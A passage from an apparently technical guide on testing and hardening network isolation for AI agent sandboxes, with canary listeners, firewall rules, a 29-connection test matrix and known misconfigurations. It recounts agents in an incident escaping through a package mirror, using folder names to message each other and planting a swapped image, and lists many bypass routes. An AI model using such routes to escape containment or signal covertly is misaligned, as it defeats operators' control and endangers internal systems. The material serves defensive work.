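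JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) calls the speed of repairs the leading factor in security. It reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Agents then found another previously unknown flaw. JFrog published 43 Artifactory flaws on four separate dates between July 27 and August 28, so even an operator who installed every update on release day would have spent the summer running software with undiscovered flaws. Updates are necessary, but the limit on outgoing connections protects the company until flaws are found and fixed.

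### Choices for a package mirror

| Choice | What it helps prevent | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only credentials, new for each run | Agents leaving files for each other, and use of a stolen credential after the run | A system to issue and cancel credentials, and agents can't publish what they build |
| Closed administration interface | Changes to the mirror's settings and accounts | Administrators have to connect from a separate network |
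| Fixed upstream registries | Downloads from an attacker's server | Packages hosted anywhere else fail until someone approves the source |
| Separate mirror for untrusted work | Tampered packages reaching production | A second server to store packages on and keep updated |
| Packages built into the image | Any need for a mirror during the run | A new image for each change, and no new packages during a task |

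OpenAI gave many of its workloads the same credential for its Artifactory mirror. If each run had its own read-only credential, the operator could tell from the mirror's log which agent made a request, and could cut off one agent without stopping the rest. But a read-only credential prevents writes only if the mirror enforces permissions correctly. On July 8, after OpenAI had removed the shared credential, an agent created folders on the mirror without logging in and used the folder names as messages.

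Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares several ways to supply the credential. Putting an ordinary token in the sandbox is simplest, but the agent's code can leak it. The sandbox can instead exchange proof of its identity for a very short-lived token, but many services don't support this. Cloudflare prefers, and sells, a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the secret to each request. NVIDIA also recommends keeping secrets from the agent in this way, and OpenAI offers a similar option for its hosted sandboxes. With the proxy, the agent's code can't copy the secret, but it can still send any request that the proxy authenticates.

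A firewall also needs to enforce the upstream list, because the mirror's own setting may fail. Another of JFrog's August advisories describes a flaw that let a user with read-only access replace the configured source of one type of repository.

A separate mirror matters most if production systems install from the current one. During the July incident, an agent got Artifactory to store an image from an attacker-controlled account under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload downloaded it. But if a company's website servers used the same mirror, a similar swap could put an agent's code into production without the agent connecting to a production machine.

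If packages are built into the image, the agent doesn't need the mirror during the run. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase installs packages with network access, and the agent then works offline by default. In the forum thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, one user reported that the installer failed to find every package, and another explained that everything has to go into the setup script. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the same trade-off in the version that runs on a user's own computer, where turning off the network blocks uploads of private data but also legitimate downloads.

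The setup phase needs protection too, because a malicious package can run its code while the network is still open. On GitLab's agent platform, the setup script runs outside the sandbox and can read the user's access tokens, so GitLab advises keeping the script short and having a security reviewer approve changes to it. GitLab also supplies a hardened image that needs no outside internet access during a run, but setup scripts can't install system packages on it, so users who need additional packages have to build their own version.

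### Should a sandbox have any way out?

OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* argues that the safest sandbox has no outbound path, even through a proxy. OpenHands, which sells software for running coding agents, blames OpenAI's choice of a proxy for the incident. A proxy is a network service that handles outside data and can have flaws, so putting one between the agent and the internet controls the agent's access but doesn't isolate it. OpenHands recommends that operators copy only the packages they need into an internal registry, replace outside services with local imitations, and block everything else at the firewall. If an agent then broke into the registry, its task might fail, but it wouldn't escape.

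That last claim depends on how the registry gets its packages. OpenHands suggests using Artifactory or Sonatype Nexus, and OpenAI was already running Artifactory internally. If the registry fetches packages from the internet on request, this is the same arrangement that failed. The design works only if the registry has no internet connection and can't reach internal systems. A separate machine, which the sandbox can't contact, must download approved packages and copy them to the registry. Even then, agents might use the registry to exchange messages unless it blocks their uploads.

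OpenHands admits that keeping the registry and the imitations up to date takes work. This could be a serious obstacle for ordinary programming, because an agent fixing a bug may need a library version released yesterday, and somebody would have to approve it before the agent could continue. If this happens several times a day, users are likely to ask for an exception or move the agent to a less restricted machine. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes intermediate settings for Codex. Users can turn the internet off or allow only particular sites and types of request, and there is a ready-made list of sites for common packages. But using that list means permitting services again, each with its own access to other systems.

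For hacking tests and models without safeguards, the stricter view seems right. OpenAI came close to it after the incident, first denying all outgoing network access from its research sandboxes and later removing Artifactory from them. Its new rules prohibit high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, although some may use a service that holds cached web content. This exception needs care because in May agents had reached the internet through an earlier web cache as well as through Artifactory. In a fixed set of tests, the operator usually knows in advance which packages the agent needs, so building them into the image takes relatively little work.

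The small company's agents do everyday programming, so giving them a mirror is reasonable if the mirror can't reach much else. The company should set up a second mirror on the agents' separate network, let it contact only the registries it needs, and keep the existing mirror for production. The sandbox would then need no exception for 172.31.2.70, and an agent that took over the new mirror would not find the database or the build server on that network.

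### Checking one permitted service

Suppose the new mirror is mirror.agents.example, at address 172.20.0.10. The company needs to check what the sandbox can do with the mirror and what the mirror can reach. For the second check below, the tester also needs a canary listener, a harmless web server they control that records every connection it receives. In this example, it runs at canary.example.net, which is not on the mirror's list of approved sites.

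```
# In the sandbox
# 1. An approved download must succeed
pip download --no-deps --no-cache-dir \
  -i https://mirror.agents.example/simple/ PACKAGE

# 2. A request for an unapproved site must fail
curl -m 10 -x https://mirror.agents.example:443 \
  http://canary.example.net/

# 3. The administration interface must be out of reach
curl -i -m 10 https://mirror.agents.example/admin/
nc -vz -w 3 172.20.0.10 22

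# On the mirror, using the mirror software's own account
# 4. Internal and unapproved connections must fail
nc -vz -w 3 172.31.2.50 5432
curl -m 10 http://canary.example.net/
```

In the first check, PACKAGE should be a package the mirror hasn't stored yet, because a stored one would download even if the mirror had lost its connection to the registry.

In the second check, the tester tries to reach the canary site by using the mirror as a general proxy. The tester should look at the canary's log as well as the mirror's reply, because a mirror may return an error after contacting the site, or ignore the request and return its own home page. The check passes only if the log shows no request. Mirrors often have other functions that fetch from an address the user supplies, such as importing a package from a link, and each needs the same test.

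The path of the administration page in the third test depends on the product. The web server in front of the mirror should refuse the request. A login page counts as a failure, because an agent that can reach it could try passwords or exploit a flaw in the login software. The `nc` command tries to open an SSH connection, which should time out.

The fourth check has to run on the mirror, because a working mirror gives the sandbox no ordinary way to request these connections. The tester should use the account the mirror runs under, since a firewall can have different rules for different accounts. If the mirror runs in a container, the tester should run the commands inside that container. If the mirror reaches the registries through a filtering proxy, the tester should also request the database's address and the canary through that proxy, which should refuse both.

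## Testing that internal connections fail and internet connections succeed

The checks on the new mirror cover only one permitted service, so the small company also needs to test the rules around the sandbox. A rule can look right in a file and have no effect. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that runs sandboxes for training agents, reports that six containers carried a label that should have denied them outgoing connections, but all six reached the internet in a live check.

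It is simple to try connecting from the sandbox to internal machines and see whether the connections fail. Most of the work is confirming that the policy caused the failures.

### Why the test needs both controls

A negative control is a test connection that must fail, and a positive control is one that must succeed. If a mistake in Docker's settings leaves the sandbox with no working network, every negative control will fail as it should, and a tester who ran only those would report that the block works. A positive control would reveal the mistake because it would fail too.

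A connection to port 6443 of an internal machine also fails if nothing is listening there, with or without a firewall, so the failure alone doesn't show that the block works. A negative control therefore needs a live listener on the target port, and the tester needs to have seen it answer.

After loading its rules, a firewall script for Anthropic's development containers (shown on CodeFactor) tests two connections. The one to example.com must fail, and the one to GitHub's API must succeed. Both are public sites, so a test of a policy that allows only internet connections needs other targets.

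In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) used a fuller set of probes when they measured how coding agents perform under security restrictions. They ran direct probes to check that each restriction worked, adversarial probes to try to get around it (for example, by connecting to a numeric address or an unusual port), and enablement probes to check that permitted actions still succeeded. If a required probe failed, they discarded the sandbox and started a new one.

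Hawk doesn't yet run a check like this. METR tells users to read the final network settings before a sensitive run. Reading them can catch a wrong setting, but it can't show whether the settings are enforced.

### Permission, sandbox and listeners

The tester should first get written permission from the owner of each network involved, here the cloud network and the office network. The permission should list the addresses, the ports and the time of the test, and name somebody who can cut off the sandbox if something goes wrong. The test will look like a port sweep, so the security team needs to know when it will run and from which address. The team can also use the test to check whether its monitoring raises an alert.

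The test sandbox should be disposable and have the same image, runtime and policy as production, but no real credentials. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* suggests listing the names of environment variables, without their values, to find any keys left behind. Aident AI sells a service that keeps credentials away from agents, but this check is free and doesn't require that service.

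Part of the test runs without the policy. Removing the rules on the real agent host would open the internal network to every sandbox there, so the company should build a spare host the same way, at 172.31.2.5 in this example. The spare host's cloud role should have no permissions, because the sandbox can reach the metadata service while the rules are off. During that time, the sandbox should run only the test scripts, with no agent.

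The test scripts should run under the agent's account, since some policies depend on which account is in use. *RecreationWorld* (2026) describes test environments for computer-using agents in which the firewall rules apply only to the agent's account. A test run as the administrator would bypass those rules and report an open network.

The tester then sets up canary listeners on machines they control. This Python program listens on six ports, records each connection and sends back a line of text that is easy to recognise:

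```python
# canary.py NAME, run on each canary machine
import contextlib, socket, sys, threading, time

def serve(port):
    server = socket.create_server(("", port))
    while True:
        client, sender = server.accept()
        print(time.strftime("%H:%M:%S"), sender[0], port, flush=True)
        with client, contextlib.suppress(OSError):
            client.sendall(f"canary {sys.argv[1]} {port}\n".encode())

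for port in (22, 443, 5432, 6443, 8080, 31000):
    threading.Thread(target=serve, args=(port,)).start()
```

The listener on the canary machine needs administrator rights to use ports below 1024. The machine's own SSH service normally occupies port 22, so the tester has to move it to another port first. The log stays on the canary machine, where code in the sandbox can't change it.

### Choosing the 29 connections

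The company tests its original arrangement, with the old package mirror at 172.31.2.70 as the only exception. It uses four internal canaries, each on a different path out of the sandbox:

| Canary | Address | Location |
|---|---|---|
| A | 172.17.0.3 | A second container on the same bridge |
| B | 172.17.0.1 | The spare host itself |
| C | 172.31.2.90 | The host's network, near the database |
| D | 192.168.20.90 | The office, through the VPN |

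Docker's own setting has to block path A, the `to_host` chain blocks path B, and the `outgoing` chain blocks paths C and D. A canary in the production network wouldn't test the sandbox policy, because the existing firewall admits only the build server, so the connection would fail even without the policy.

Five of the six ports belong to services that the company wants to protect. The sixth, 31000, tests whether the block also covers unlisted ports.

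Testing four canaries on six ports each makes 24 connections that must fail. One attempt each to reach the metadata service and the internal name server must also fail. Three public connections must succeed, so the test has 29 rows. Kubernetes' *KEP-1611* proposed a similar layout for the project's own network policy tests, a "reachability matrix" in which every pair of pods has an expected result.

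A second short program makes the connections from inside the sandbox. It reports whether an error came before or after the connection opened:

```python
# check.py ADDRESS PORT, run in the sandbox
import socket, sys
address, port = sys.argv[1], int(sys.argv[2])
stage = "before connecting:"
try:
    with socket.create_connection((address, port), timeout=3) as link:
        stage = "after connecting:"
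        print(address, port, "reply:", link.recv(100))
except OSError as error:
    print(address, port, stage, error)
```

These commands then run all 29 rows:

```
# 24 internal connections, which must fail
for address in 172.17.0.3 172.17.0.1 172.31.2.90 192.168.20.90; do
  for port in 22 443 5432 6443 8080 31000; do
    python3 check.py $address $port
  done
done

# Metadata service and internal name server, which must fail
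curl -sS -o /dev/null -m 3 --noproxy '*' -w '%{http_code}\n' \
  http://169.254.169.254/
dig +time=3 +tries=1 @172.31.0.2 canary-c.corp.example

# 3 public connections, which must succeed
python3 check.py 203.0.113.10 443
python3 check.py canary.example.net 443
curl -sS -o /dev/null -m 10 -w '%{http_code}\n' https://pypi.org/
```

The internal canaries have numeric addresses so that a failed name lookup isn't mistaken for a block. *RecreationWorld* also uses numeric public addresses to check its offline sandboxes.

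The metadata check requests only the base address, because any response from it shows that the sandbox can reach the service. Requesting a credential path would print working keys into the test's output.

The `dig` command queries the internal name server for canary C's address. The tester has to add canary C's name to the server before the test.

The public rows help locate a fault. The first two test connections to the same canary outside the company, first by address and then by name. If only the second fails, the problem is in name lookup. The third row tests an encrypted connection to a site the agent uses.

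Each blocked connection takes the full three seconds to time out, so the 26 blocked rows take 78 seconds. Without that limit, Linux would by default keep trying for 131 seconds (127 before Linux 6.5), according to l2dy's *Number of retries*, and the 25 blocked TCP connections alone would take about 55 minutes. Linux first retries after one second, so a three-second limit still leaves time to resend a lost packet.

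A time limit that is too short can make a slow service look blocked. A comment in Google's authentication library describes this risk for the library's metadata server check. The company can check for this problem by using the same limit in the run without the policy. If a row's connection takes more than three seconds in that run, the limit is too short.

### Running the test without and with the policy

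The first run is a baseline with no policy. The tester removes the company's firewall table from the spare host, lets containers connect to each other, and runs the script. All 29 rows should succeed.

An internal row that fails at this point can't be used to test the policy. The canary may have crashed, or a cloud security group may be blocking its ports. The tester should fix the problem and repeat the baseline. If the company has turned off the spare host's metadata service, the metadata row will fail in both runs, and the tester should record it as "not tested" instead of "blocked".

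For the second run, the tester installs the production policy and starts a new sandbox. In the old sandbox, a connection left over from the baseline could keep working, since the `to_host` chain accepts traffic on existing connections. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that, when a sandbox's policy changes, automatically closes every connection opened under the old policy before reporting the new one as in force.

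With the policy in place, 26 rows should fail and three should succeed. Straight afterwards, the tester should connect to each canary from a machine that the policy doesn't restrict. This shows that the listeners hadn't stopped between the two runs.

Another approach is to run two sandboxes side by side. In Agent Sandbox's demonstration, both try to download the same code from GitHub, but only one has permission. The download succeeds in that one and times out in the other. When the second sandbox also gets permission, its download succeeds, which shows that the sandbox was working all along.

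### Comparing the logs

The sandbox's own output shows that a connection failed, but it doesn't show where. The company can make its firewall record each drop by adding a log instruction to the rules:

```
ip daddr @internal4 log prefix "sandbox-drop " drop
```

The last line of the `to_host` chain needs the same addition. The command `journalctl -k --grep sandbox-drop` then lists the dropped packets. In Kubernetes with Cilium, `hubble observe --verdict DROPPED` gives a similar list.

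The firewall log should contain 20 different combinations of address and port: six each for B, C and D, and one each for the metadata service and the name server. The six for A may be missing, because Docker's own rule may drop that traffic without logging it. The tester should count combinations rather than lines, because retries add several lines for each attempt.

The canary logs from the second run should contain only the public connections and the tester's own check afterwards. In the baseline, A and B record the sandbox's address, 172.17.0.2, while C and D normally record the spare host's address because address translation replaces the sandbox's. The tester may therefore have to match entries by time and port.

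The firewall log is weaker evidence than the canary logs. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* has an audit mode that records the connections it would deny but lets them through. This is useful for previewing a policy, but if somebody forgot to turn it off, the log would show denials even though the proxy was blocking nothing.

A listener can also miss packets that reach it, because it records only completed connections. If the sandbox's packets reach canary C but the replies get lost, the sandbox times out and the listener records nothing. A packet capture on the canary machine, for example with `tcpdump`, would show that the packets arrived.

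### A failed row and its cause

Suppose the second run gives these results:

| Canary | 22 | 443 | 5432 | 6443 | 8080 | 31000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, second container | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| B, spare host | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| C, near the database | Timeout | **Reply** | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
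| D, office | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |

| Other row | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata service | Timeout | Timeout |
| Internal name server | Timeout | Timeout |
| Public canary, by address | Reply | Reply |
| Public canary, by name | Reply | Reply |
| pypi.org | 200 | 200 |

Of the 29 rows, 28 are correct. In the other, the sandbox reached canary C on port 443 and received its reply. The canary's log has a matching entry from 172.31.2.5, and the firewall log lists 19 combinations instead of 20.

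The rows around the failure narrow down the cause. Port 22 on canary C timed out, so the block list covers its address. Port 443 on canary D also timed out, so the firewall doesn't allow port 443 to every address. A rule ahead of the block list must be accepting port 443 for a group of addresses that includes 172.31.2.90.

Only the package mirror's exception could do that. In the rule file, the tester finds that somebody has written it for the whole subnet:

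```
ip daddr 172.31.2.0/24 tcp dport 443 accept
```

With this rule, the sandbox could open any administration page on port 443 in that subnet. The tester changes the range back to 172.31.2.70 and runs all 29 rows again, because the edit could have broken something else.

The test found this mistake because one canary was on the mirror's subnet and listened on the mirror's port. If all the canaries had been in the office, every row would have passed. The three private ranges contain about 17.9 million addresses with 65,535 ports each, which makes more than a trillion possible connections. The test tries 24 of them, so it can't prove that the others fail. The tester has to read the rules to see which ranges they cover, and use the canaries to check that the host enforces them.

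The result also applies only to the spare host. The company should repeat the second run in a disposable sandbox on the real agent host, which is safe because that run doesn't remove any rules. Even then, the test can't rule out a route through a service that the sandbox is allowed to use, such as the mirror.

### Reading a timeout, a refusal, a reset and an accepted connection

A TCP connection starts with a request packet. Nmap's *Port Scanning Techniques*, from the manual of a widely used port scanner, describes the possible answers. A port with a listener sends an acceptance, a port without one sends a reset, and silence after several attempts suggests a filter. The sandbox's program reports these answers as different errors:

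| Result in the sandbox | Usual meaning | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout before connecting | A firewall dropped the request | The machine is off, no route leads to it, or its reply got lost |
| Connection refused | The request arrived, but nothing listens on that port | A firewall rejected the request and sent an error |
| Accepted, then reset | A proxy accepted the connection but couldn't complete it | The service closed the connection itself |
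| Accepted, with the canary's reply | The sandbox reached the canary | None |

Testers misread a refused connection more often than any other result, because it looks like a block. Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics* classes a port that refuses connections as "closed", which means that the scanner can reach it. If somebody later starts a service on that port, the sandbox will be able to use it.

A firewall can also refuse a connection. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot "Connection refused" or "Connection timed out" errors* tells users whose SSH connection is refused to check the machine's firewall and whether SSH is running. In nftables, the plain `reject` instruction produces the same "Connection refused" error as a closed port. The script for Anthropic's containers sends a different rejection, which Linux programs usually report as "No route to host".

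The expected result in the table should therefore specify the kind of failure. The company's rules drop packets silently, so connections in all 26 blocked rows should time out. A refusal in any of them would be suspicious, even though the connection failed, because those rules never send refusals. In the system that Davidovich and colleagues built, however, a connection that skips the proxy should be refused.

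An HTTP error can also mean that the sandbox reached an internal service. AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* explains that if a machine requires tokens, a request without a token gets a 401 error. The metadata service sends that error, so a sandbox that receives it has reached the service. Google's metadata service also denies requests that lack a particular header, according to Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata*.

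Aident AI's example script makes this mistake. It runs `curl --fail`, which treats any HTTP error as a failure, and prints "EXPECTED_METADATA_BLOCK" if the command fails. On a host that requires tokens, which is the safer setting, the script would print that message even if nothing blocked the connection. The command in the 29-row test prints the status code instead. A code of 000 means no answer came, and any other code means the sandbox reached something.

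When a sandbox uses a filtering proxy, a 403 error may mean that the block is working, because the proxy may have refused the request itself. The `--noproxy '*'` option in the metadata check makes curl ignore the proxy settings and try the direct route. The tester should therefore repeat the check through the proxy and look in the proxy's log to see whether it refused the request or passed it on.

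In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test TCP connections instead of checking status codes. Each training sandbox tries to connect to three metadata addresses as it starts, and the run stops if any of them responds.

### When every port looks open

A transparent proxy can make a connection appear to succeed even when the sandbox hasn't reached the destination. In some Hawk sandboxes, a proxy intercepts all TCP connections and accepts each one before trying to contact the destination. If the destination refuses or doesn't answer, the proxy resets the connection. According to METR's manual, a port scan in such a sandbox finds every port open.

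Many testers would use `nc -z`, which checks only whether a connection opens. In this setup, it would probably give false alarms for all 24 internal rows. `check.py` would instead report a reset after connecting, and the canary logs would be empty. The canaries send a reply because a proxy can accept a connection on its own but can't produce the line "canary C 443" without reaching canary C.

The same thing can happen in an ordinary Kubernetes cluster. Istio is software that sends a cluster's traffic through local proxies. In the forum thread *Istio enabled pods and egress connections*, a user's test tool reported successful connections to google.com on port 8777 and every other port the user tried. Each time, it had connected to the local proxy instead. When the user removed the proxy, the tool gave correct results.

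Hawk's proxy can mislead a tester in other ways too:

| What the tester sees | Why it happens |
|---|---|
| An internal name seems to resolve | Almost any name gets a placeholder address, even if no such machine exists |
| A public site seems unreachable with `nc -N` | The program closes its sending side early, and the proxy then ends the whole connection |
| Some ports refuse connections during a large scan | The proxy keeps track of 8,192 destinations at a time and refuses new ones beyond that |

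The last case is the most dangerous because it looks like a successful block. A fast scan of all 65,535 ports on one machine could exceed the table's limit, and the tester might think the policy caused the resulting refusals. Testing a short list of canaries one at a time stays well below the limit.

### Adding IPv6, UDP and single addresses

The 29 rows use only IPv4. To test IPv6, the company gives canary C an address in its cloud range, such as 2001:db8:40::90, and runs a second copy of the listener with `family=socket.AF_INET6` added to the `create_server` call. Connections to the same six ports must fail, and a connection to a public IPv6 canary, which the test also needs, must succeed.

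That positive control matters because many sandboxes have no IPv6. In those sandboxes, every internal IPv6 row also fails in the baseline, usually with "Network is unreachable". The sandbox is safe for now, but the test hasn't shown that the IPv6 rules work, and any gap in them would be exposed when somebody turned IPv6 on.

The IPv6 metadata address needs its own row. AWS leaves fd00:ec2::254 off unless an administrator enables it, and the IPv4 address stays on when they do. Liu and colleagues include the IPv6 address in their startup check, but on a machine where it is off, that test passes even if the policy doesn't block it.

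UDP is harder to test because a service may not reply to a message it receives. Silence could mean that the message arrived or that a firewall dropped it. Nmap labels a port "open|filtered" when it gets no reply. The tester needs a UDP canary that records every message and replies to it, and should use the canary's log to decide whether the row passes.

The internal name lookup already tests UDP on port 53, and the lookup of the public canary's name is a positive control. The company could also send a UDP message to canary C on port 623, which server hardware controllers use. Some sandboxes make a block easier to recognize. In Hawk's setup with the transparent proxy, for example, UDP messages other than name lookups fail at once with "Operation not permitted".

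The company's block list also has four individual public addresses, such as the staff dashboard's. A canary at a different address can't test those entries, so the tester has to connect to the real services, with permission, and send them nothing. Because these services wait for the client to send something first, `check.py` may report a timeout after connecting, which still counts as reaching them.

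The baseline is especially useful for the customer database at the hosting company, which accepts connections only from the real agent host's public address and so would reject the spare host even with no policy. The company would have to allow the spare host through the database's firewall during the test. Otherwise the row would pass even if the policy didn't work.

Adding seven IPv6 rows, one UDP row and four single addresses brings the number of rows that must fail to 38. At three seconds each, they take just under two minutes.

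### Testing names that lead to internal addresses

If the company adds a filtering proxy, it also has to test names that resolve to internal addresses. The tester creates a public name, such as inside.example.net, whose address is 172.31.2.90, and requests it through the proxy:

```
curl -sS -m 10 -x http://PROXY:3128 http://inside.example.net:8080/
```

PROXY stands for the proxy's address. The tester should first look up the name from the proxy's machine, because some name servers remove private addresses from public answers, which would make the request fail without testing the proxy's own check.

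As a baseline, the tester turns the address check off and confirms that the request reaches canary C. The tester should then turn the check back on and run the request twice, once with the proxy's normal rules and once after adding the name and port to the proxy's allowed list. The second request would catch an exemption like the one in Docker's older proxy. Canary C's log must show neither request, whatever error the proxy returns.

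## Why a configured block may not work, and how to catch it

The small company's test found a mistake that was visible in the rule file. Other faults are harder to find because the file is correct. Sometimes no program applies the rule, or another setting cancels it, or the traffic takes a path the rule doesn't cover. An operator who only reads the settings will think the block works.

| Fault | What the operator sees | Check that finds it |
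|---|---|---|
| A label with no rules behind it | The right label on the sandbox | Test a sandbox created in the same way as the agents' sandboxes |
| Network software that ignores policies | The policy listed without errors | Block everything for one test pod, then try a public canary |
| A strict setting that has no effect | An empty list of allowed sites | Test every policy in use, including the strictest |
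| A new feature that turns off an older filter | Stricter settings than before | Repeat the metadata check after the change |
| A second policy that adds access | The first policy, unchanged | List every policy that applies to the pod |
| A neighbouring container that opens the internet | A container that asks for no internet access | Run the test in each container |
| A program that ignores the proxy settings | No entry in the proxy's log | Repeat the connection with the proxy settings off |
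| Unfiltered IPv6 | Correct results in every IPv4 row | Run `ip -6 route` in the sandbox, then the IPv6 rows |
| Open incoming connections | Correct results in every outgoing row | Connect to the sandbox from another machine |

### Rules that nothing applies

The six pods that reached the internet at Amazon all had a label marking them as denied outgoing connections, but the label itself doesn't block anything. *Sandman* traces the fault to the program that creates the pods. Amazon had patched this program for some of its large training runs so that it also installed firewall rules in each pod, but an unpatched version created the six test pods.

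Another 2,540 pods in the same namespace had the label, and all of them had the rules. An engineer who inspected a sample of those pods would have found nothing wrong. The program now applies the label only if it also installs the rules.

Kubernetes network policies can fail in a similar way. Kubernetes accepts and stores a policy even if the cluster's network plug-in doesn't enforce policies. Flannel, for example, doesn't enforce them when it runs by itself. The policy still appears in `kubectl get networkpolicy`, and Kubernetes reports no error.

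A policy also has no effect on a pod it doesn't select, and one missing label can leave a pod unselected. METR guards against this with two policies. One cluster-wide policy selects pods by their own label, and another selects every pod in the namespaces set aside for sandboxes, whatever its labels. Both policies depend on Kubernetes. If a developer runs the same task in Docker on a laptop, METR's block on its cloud network doesn't apply, so METR tells users of other systems to verify the isolation themselves.

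Rules loaded into the small company's host firewall with the `nft` command disappear when the machine restarts, unless the operator has saved them in a file that loads at startup. Docker may still restart the old containers, which would then run without those rules.

### Strict settings that have no effect

An operator who wants to block all network access might give the sandbox an empty list of allowed domains. In Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, a tool that restricts programs without using a container, this once had the opposite of its documented effect. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) explains that versions before 0.0.16 didn't properly enforce the network restrictions when the list was empty, so code in the sandbox could make outside connections. CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025) credits a user with reporting the bug. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16, and the advisory came out on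 December 4, 2025.

The flaw has a severity score of only 1.8 out of 10, which seems low to someone who chose the strictest setting for a reason. It would also have been easy to miss in testing, because it affected only policies with no allowed domains. A tester who allowed one site would have seen the tool block the others.

*Network filter*, part of the manual for a sandbox tool used on shared research computers, describes a "filtered" mode in which the filter can compare only port numbers. Users can still add host names to the block list, or an asterisk for every destination, but the filter skips those entries. It reports this only if the user has turned on detailed messages, so the user may never notice. If a user blocks port 443 on 10.0.0.0/8, the filter blocks port 443 everywhere. The user will notice that mistake within minutes because it cuts the agent off from most websites.

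Changing the sandbox's runtime can also affect the network block. *Sandman* notes that gVisor, which puts its own kernel between a container and the host kernel, only partly supports the packet filter behind Amazon's outgoing rules. An operator who switched to gVisor for stronger isolation could therefore weaken the block if the rules ran inside the container.

### Settings that cancel each other

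In *Escaping GKE gVisor sandboxing using metadata*, the cloud company Koyeb found that turning on one protection in GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, had turned off another. GKE normally stopped pods in its gVisor sandbox from reaching the metadata service, and Google's documentation gave a command that should fail if the block was working. But when Koyeb enabled network policies to restrict the pods further, GKE dropped its own filter, and the pods could reach the metadata service.

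Depending on the cluster's configuration, an attacker could have used the exposed data to impersonate a machine in the cluster or take control of one. Koyeb blocked 169.254.169.254 in its own policy as a stopgap and reported the bug to Google, which fixed it quickly. The post is undated, but its commands use node version 1.16.13, which suggests it was written in 2020. The same kind of bug could occur in other products, and people rarely test for new openings after making a system stricter.

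In standard Kubernetes, a second policy can also undo the first without changing the first policy's file, so comparing that file with a saved copy won't reveal the problem. For the example policy, `kubectl get networkpolicy -n agents` should list only `internet-only`.

METR's Hawk grants internet access to the whole sandbox, which could surprise somebody used to Docker. If a task has one container for the agent and another for hidden tests, giving the agent's container internet access also gives it to the test container, unless the test container is set to `network_mode: none`. Hawk won't run a task that configures one container for internet access and another for an internal network, because it can't apply both settings.

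A forgotten debugging option can have the same effect as a bad rule. *Configure the network egress jail* describes a tool that blocks Claude sessions from reaching internal addresses other than those of approved machines. The exceptions are in a system folder outside the project, so a compromised session can't add its own. But setting one environment variable to 0 turns off the entire block and overrides the configuration file. If somebody sets it while debugging and forgets to remove it, the file will still show the block as on.

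### Traffic that the rule does not cover

Even ordinary programs can ignore the environment variables that direct their traffic to a filtering proxy. According to METR, Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, has read them fully only since versions 22.21 and 24.5. If the proxy is the sandbox's only route out, an older version would fail to connect. If there is also a direct route, it would bypass the filter, and a tester who used only `curl`, which does read the variables, would wrongly conclude that the filter worked.

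One firewall for coding agents sends web traffic through the proxy software Squid, which listened only on IPv4, although the agent's container also had IPv6. Some Node.js requests failed as a result, which a user could easily have mistaken for an ordinary proxy fault. The firewall originally turned off IPv6 in the container only if the host had no tool for filtering it, and if turning it off failed, the firewall logged a warning and carried on. In *fix*, a change to the firewall's code, lpcox made the firewall always turn off IPv6 in that container.

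A block on outgoing connections also doesn't stop other machines from connecting to the sandbox. Each of Amazon's sandboxes runs a small server that receives commands from the training program. In an earlier version, this server required no password. In a live check, an unrelated pod connected to sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked and ran commands in them. If one of those sandboxes had been grading an agent's work, the other pod could have changed the grade. Amazon's engineers saw no sign that anyone had done this, but they didn't audit for it.

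The server now requires a separate token for each sandbox, and firewall rules accept connections only from the training program's pods and the sandbox's own host. The small company's Kubernetes policy has the same gap because it covers only outgoing traffic. Adding `Ingress` to its `policyTypes`, without any ingress rules, would block incoming connections from other pods.

### A start-up test that checks the wrong addresses

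The two test connections in the firewall script for Anthropic's development containers, to example.com and GitHub, would have caught several of the faults above. But published copies of the script also contain three broad exceptions, and neither test connection would reveal them:

- The script finds the container's gateway and allows all traffic to the surrounding /24 range. On Docker's usual bridge, this is 172.17.0.0/24, which includes the host's bridge address and other containers.
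- It allows SSH on port 22 to any address, internal or public.
- It allows name lookups over UDP to any server.

If the small company replaced its own rules with this script and ran the 29-row test again, 15 of the 26 connections that must fail would succeed: all six ports on canary A, all six on canary B, port 22 on canaries C and D, and the lookup on the internal name server. The script would still report that its verification had passed. It also sets no IPv6 rules, so any IPv6 connection the container had would be unfiltered.

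Anthropic wrote the script to limit which websites a coding agent can contact and doesn't present it as a barrier between the agent and a company's network. An older version of Anthropic's *Development containers* states that the firewall permits outgoing DNS and SSH. The current version calls the setup "a working example rather than a maintained base image" and recommends using it only with trusted code. An operator who copies the script should narrow the three exceptions and add an internal canary to the start-up test.

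### Refusing to start without the rule

Many of these faults would be harmless if the agent couldn't start until the block had passed a short test. On the small company's Docker host, a script like this one could launch every sandbox. It assumes that `check.py` is on the host and in the sandbox's image, and that canary C and the public canary are always running.

```
#!/bin/bash
# start-sandbox.sh, run as administrator on the agent host
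set -eu

# 1. Both firewall chains must be loaded
nft list chain inet sandbox outgoing >/dev/null
nft list chain inet sandbox to_host >/dev/null

# 2. Canary C must answer the host
python3 check.py 172.31.2.90 443 | grep -q "reply: b'canary"

# 3. Start the sandbox without the agent, and remove it at the end
box=$(docker run -d --dns 8.8.8.8 --dns 1.1.1.1 \
  --add-host mirror.corp.example:172.31.2.70 IMAGE sleep infinity)
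trap 'docker rm -f "$box" >/dev/null' EXIT

# 4. The sandbox must reach the public canary but not canary C
docker exec "$box" python3 check.py 203.0.113.10 443 |
  grep -q "reply: b'canary"
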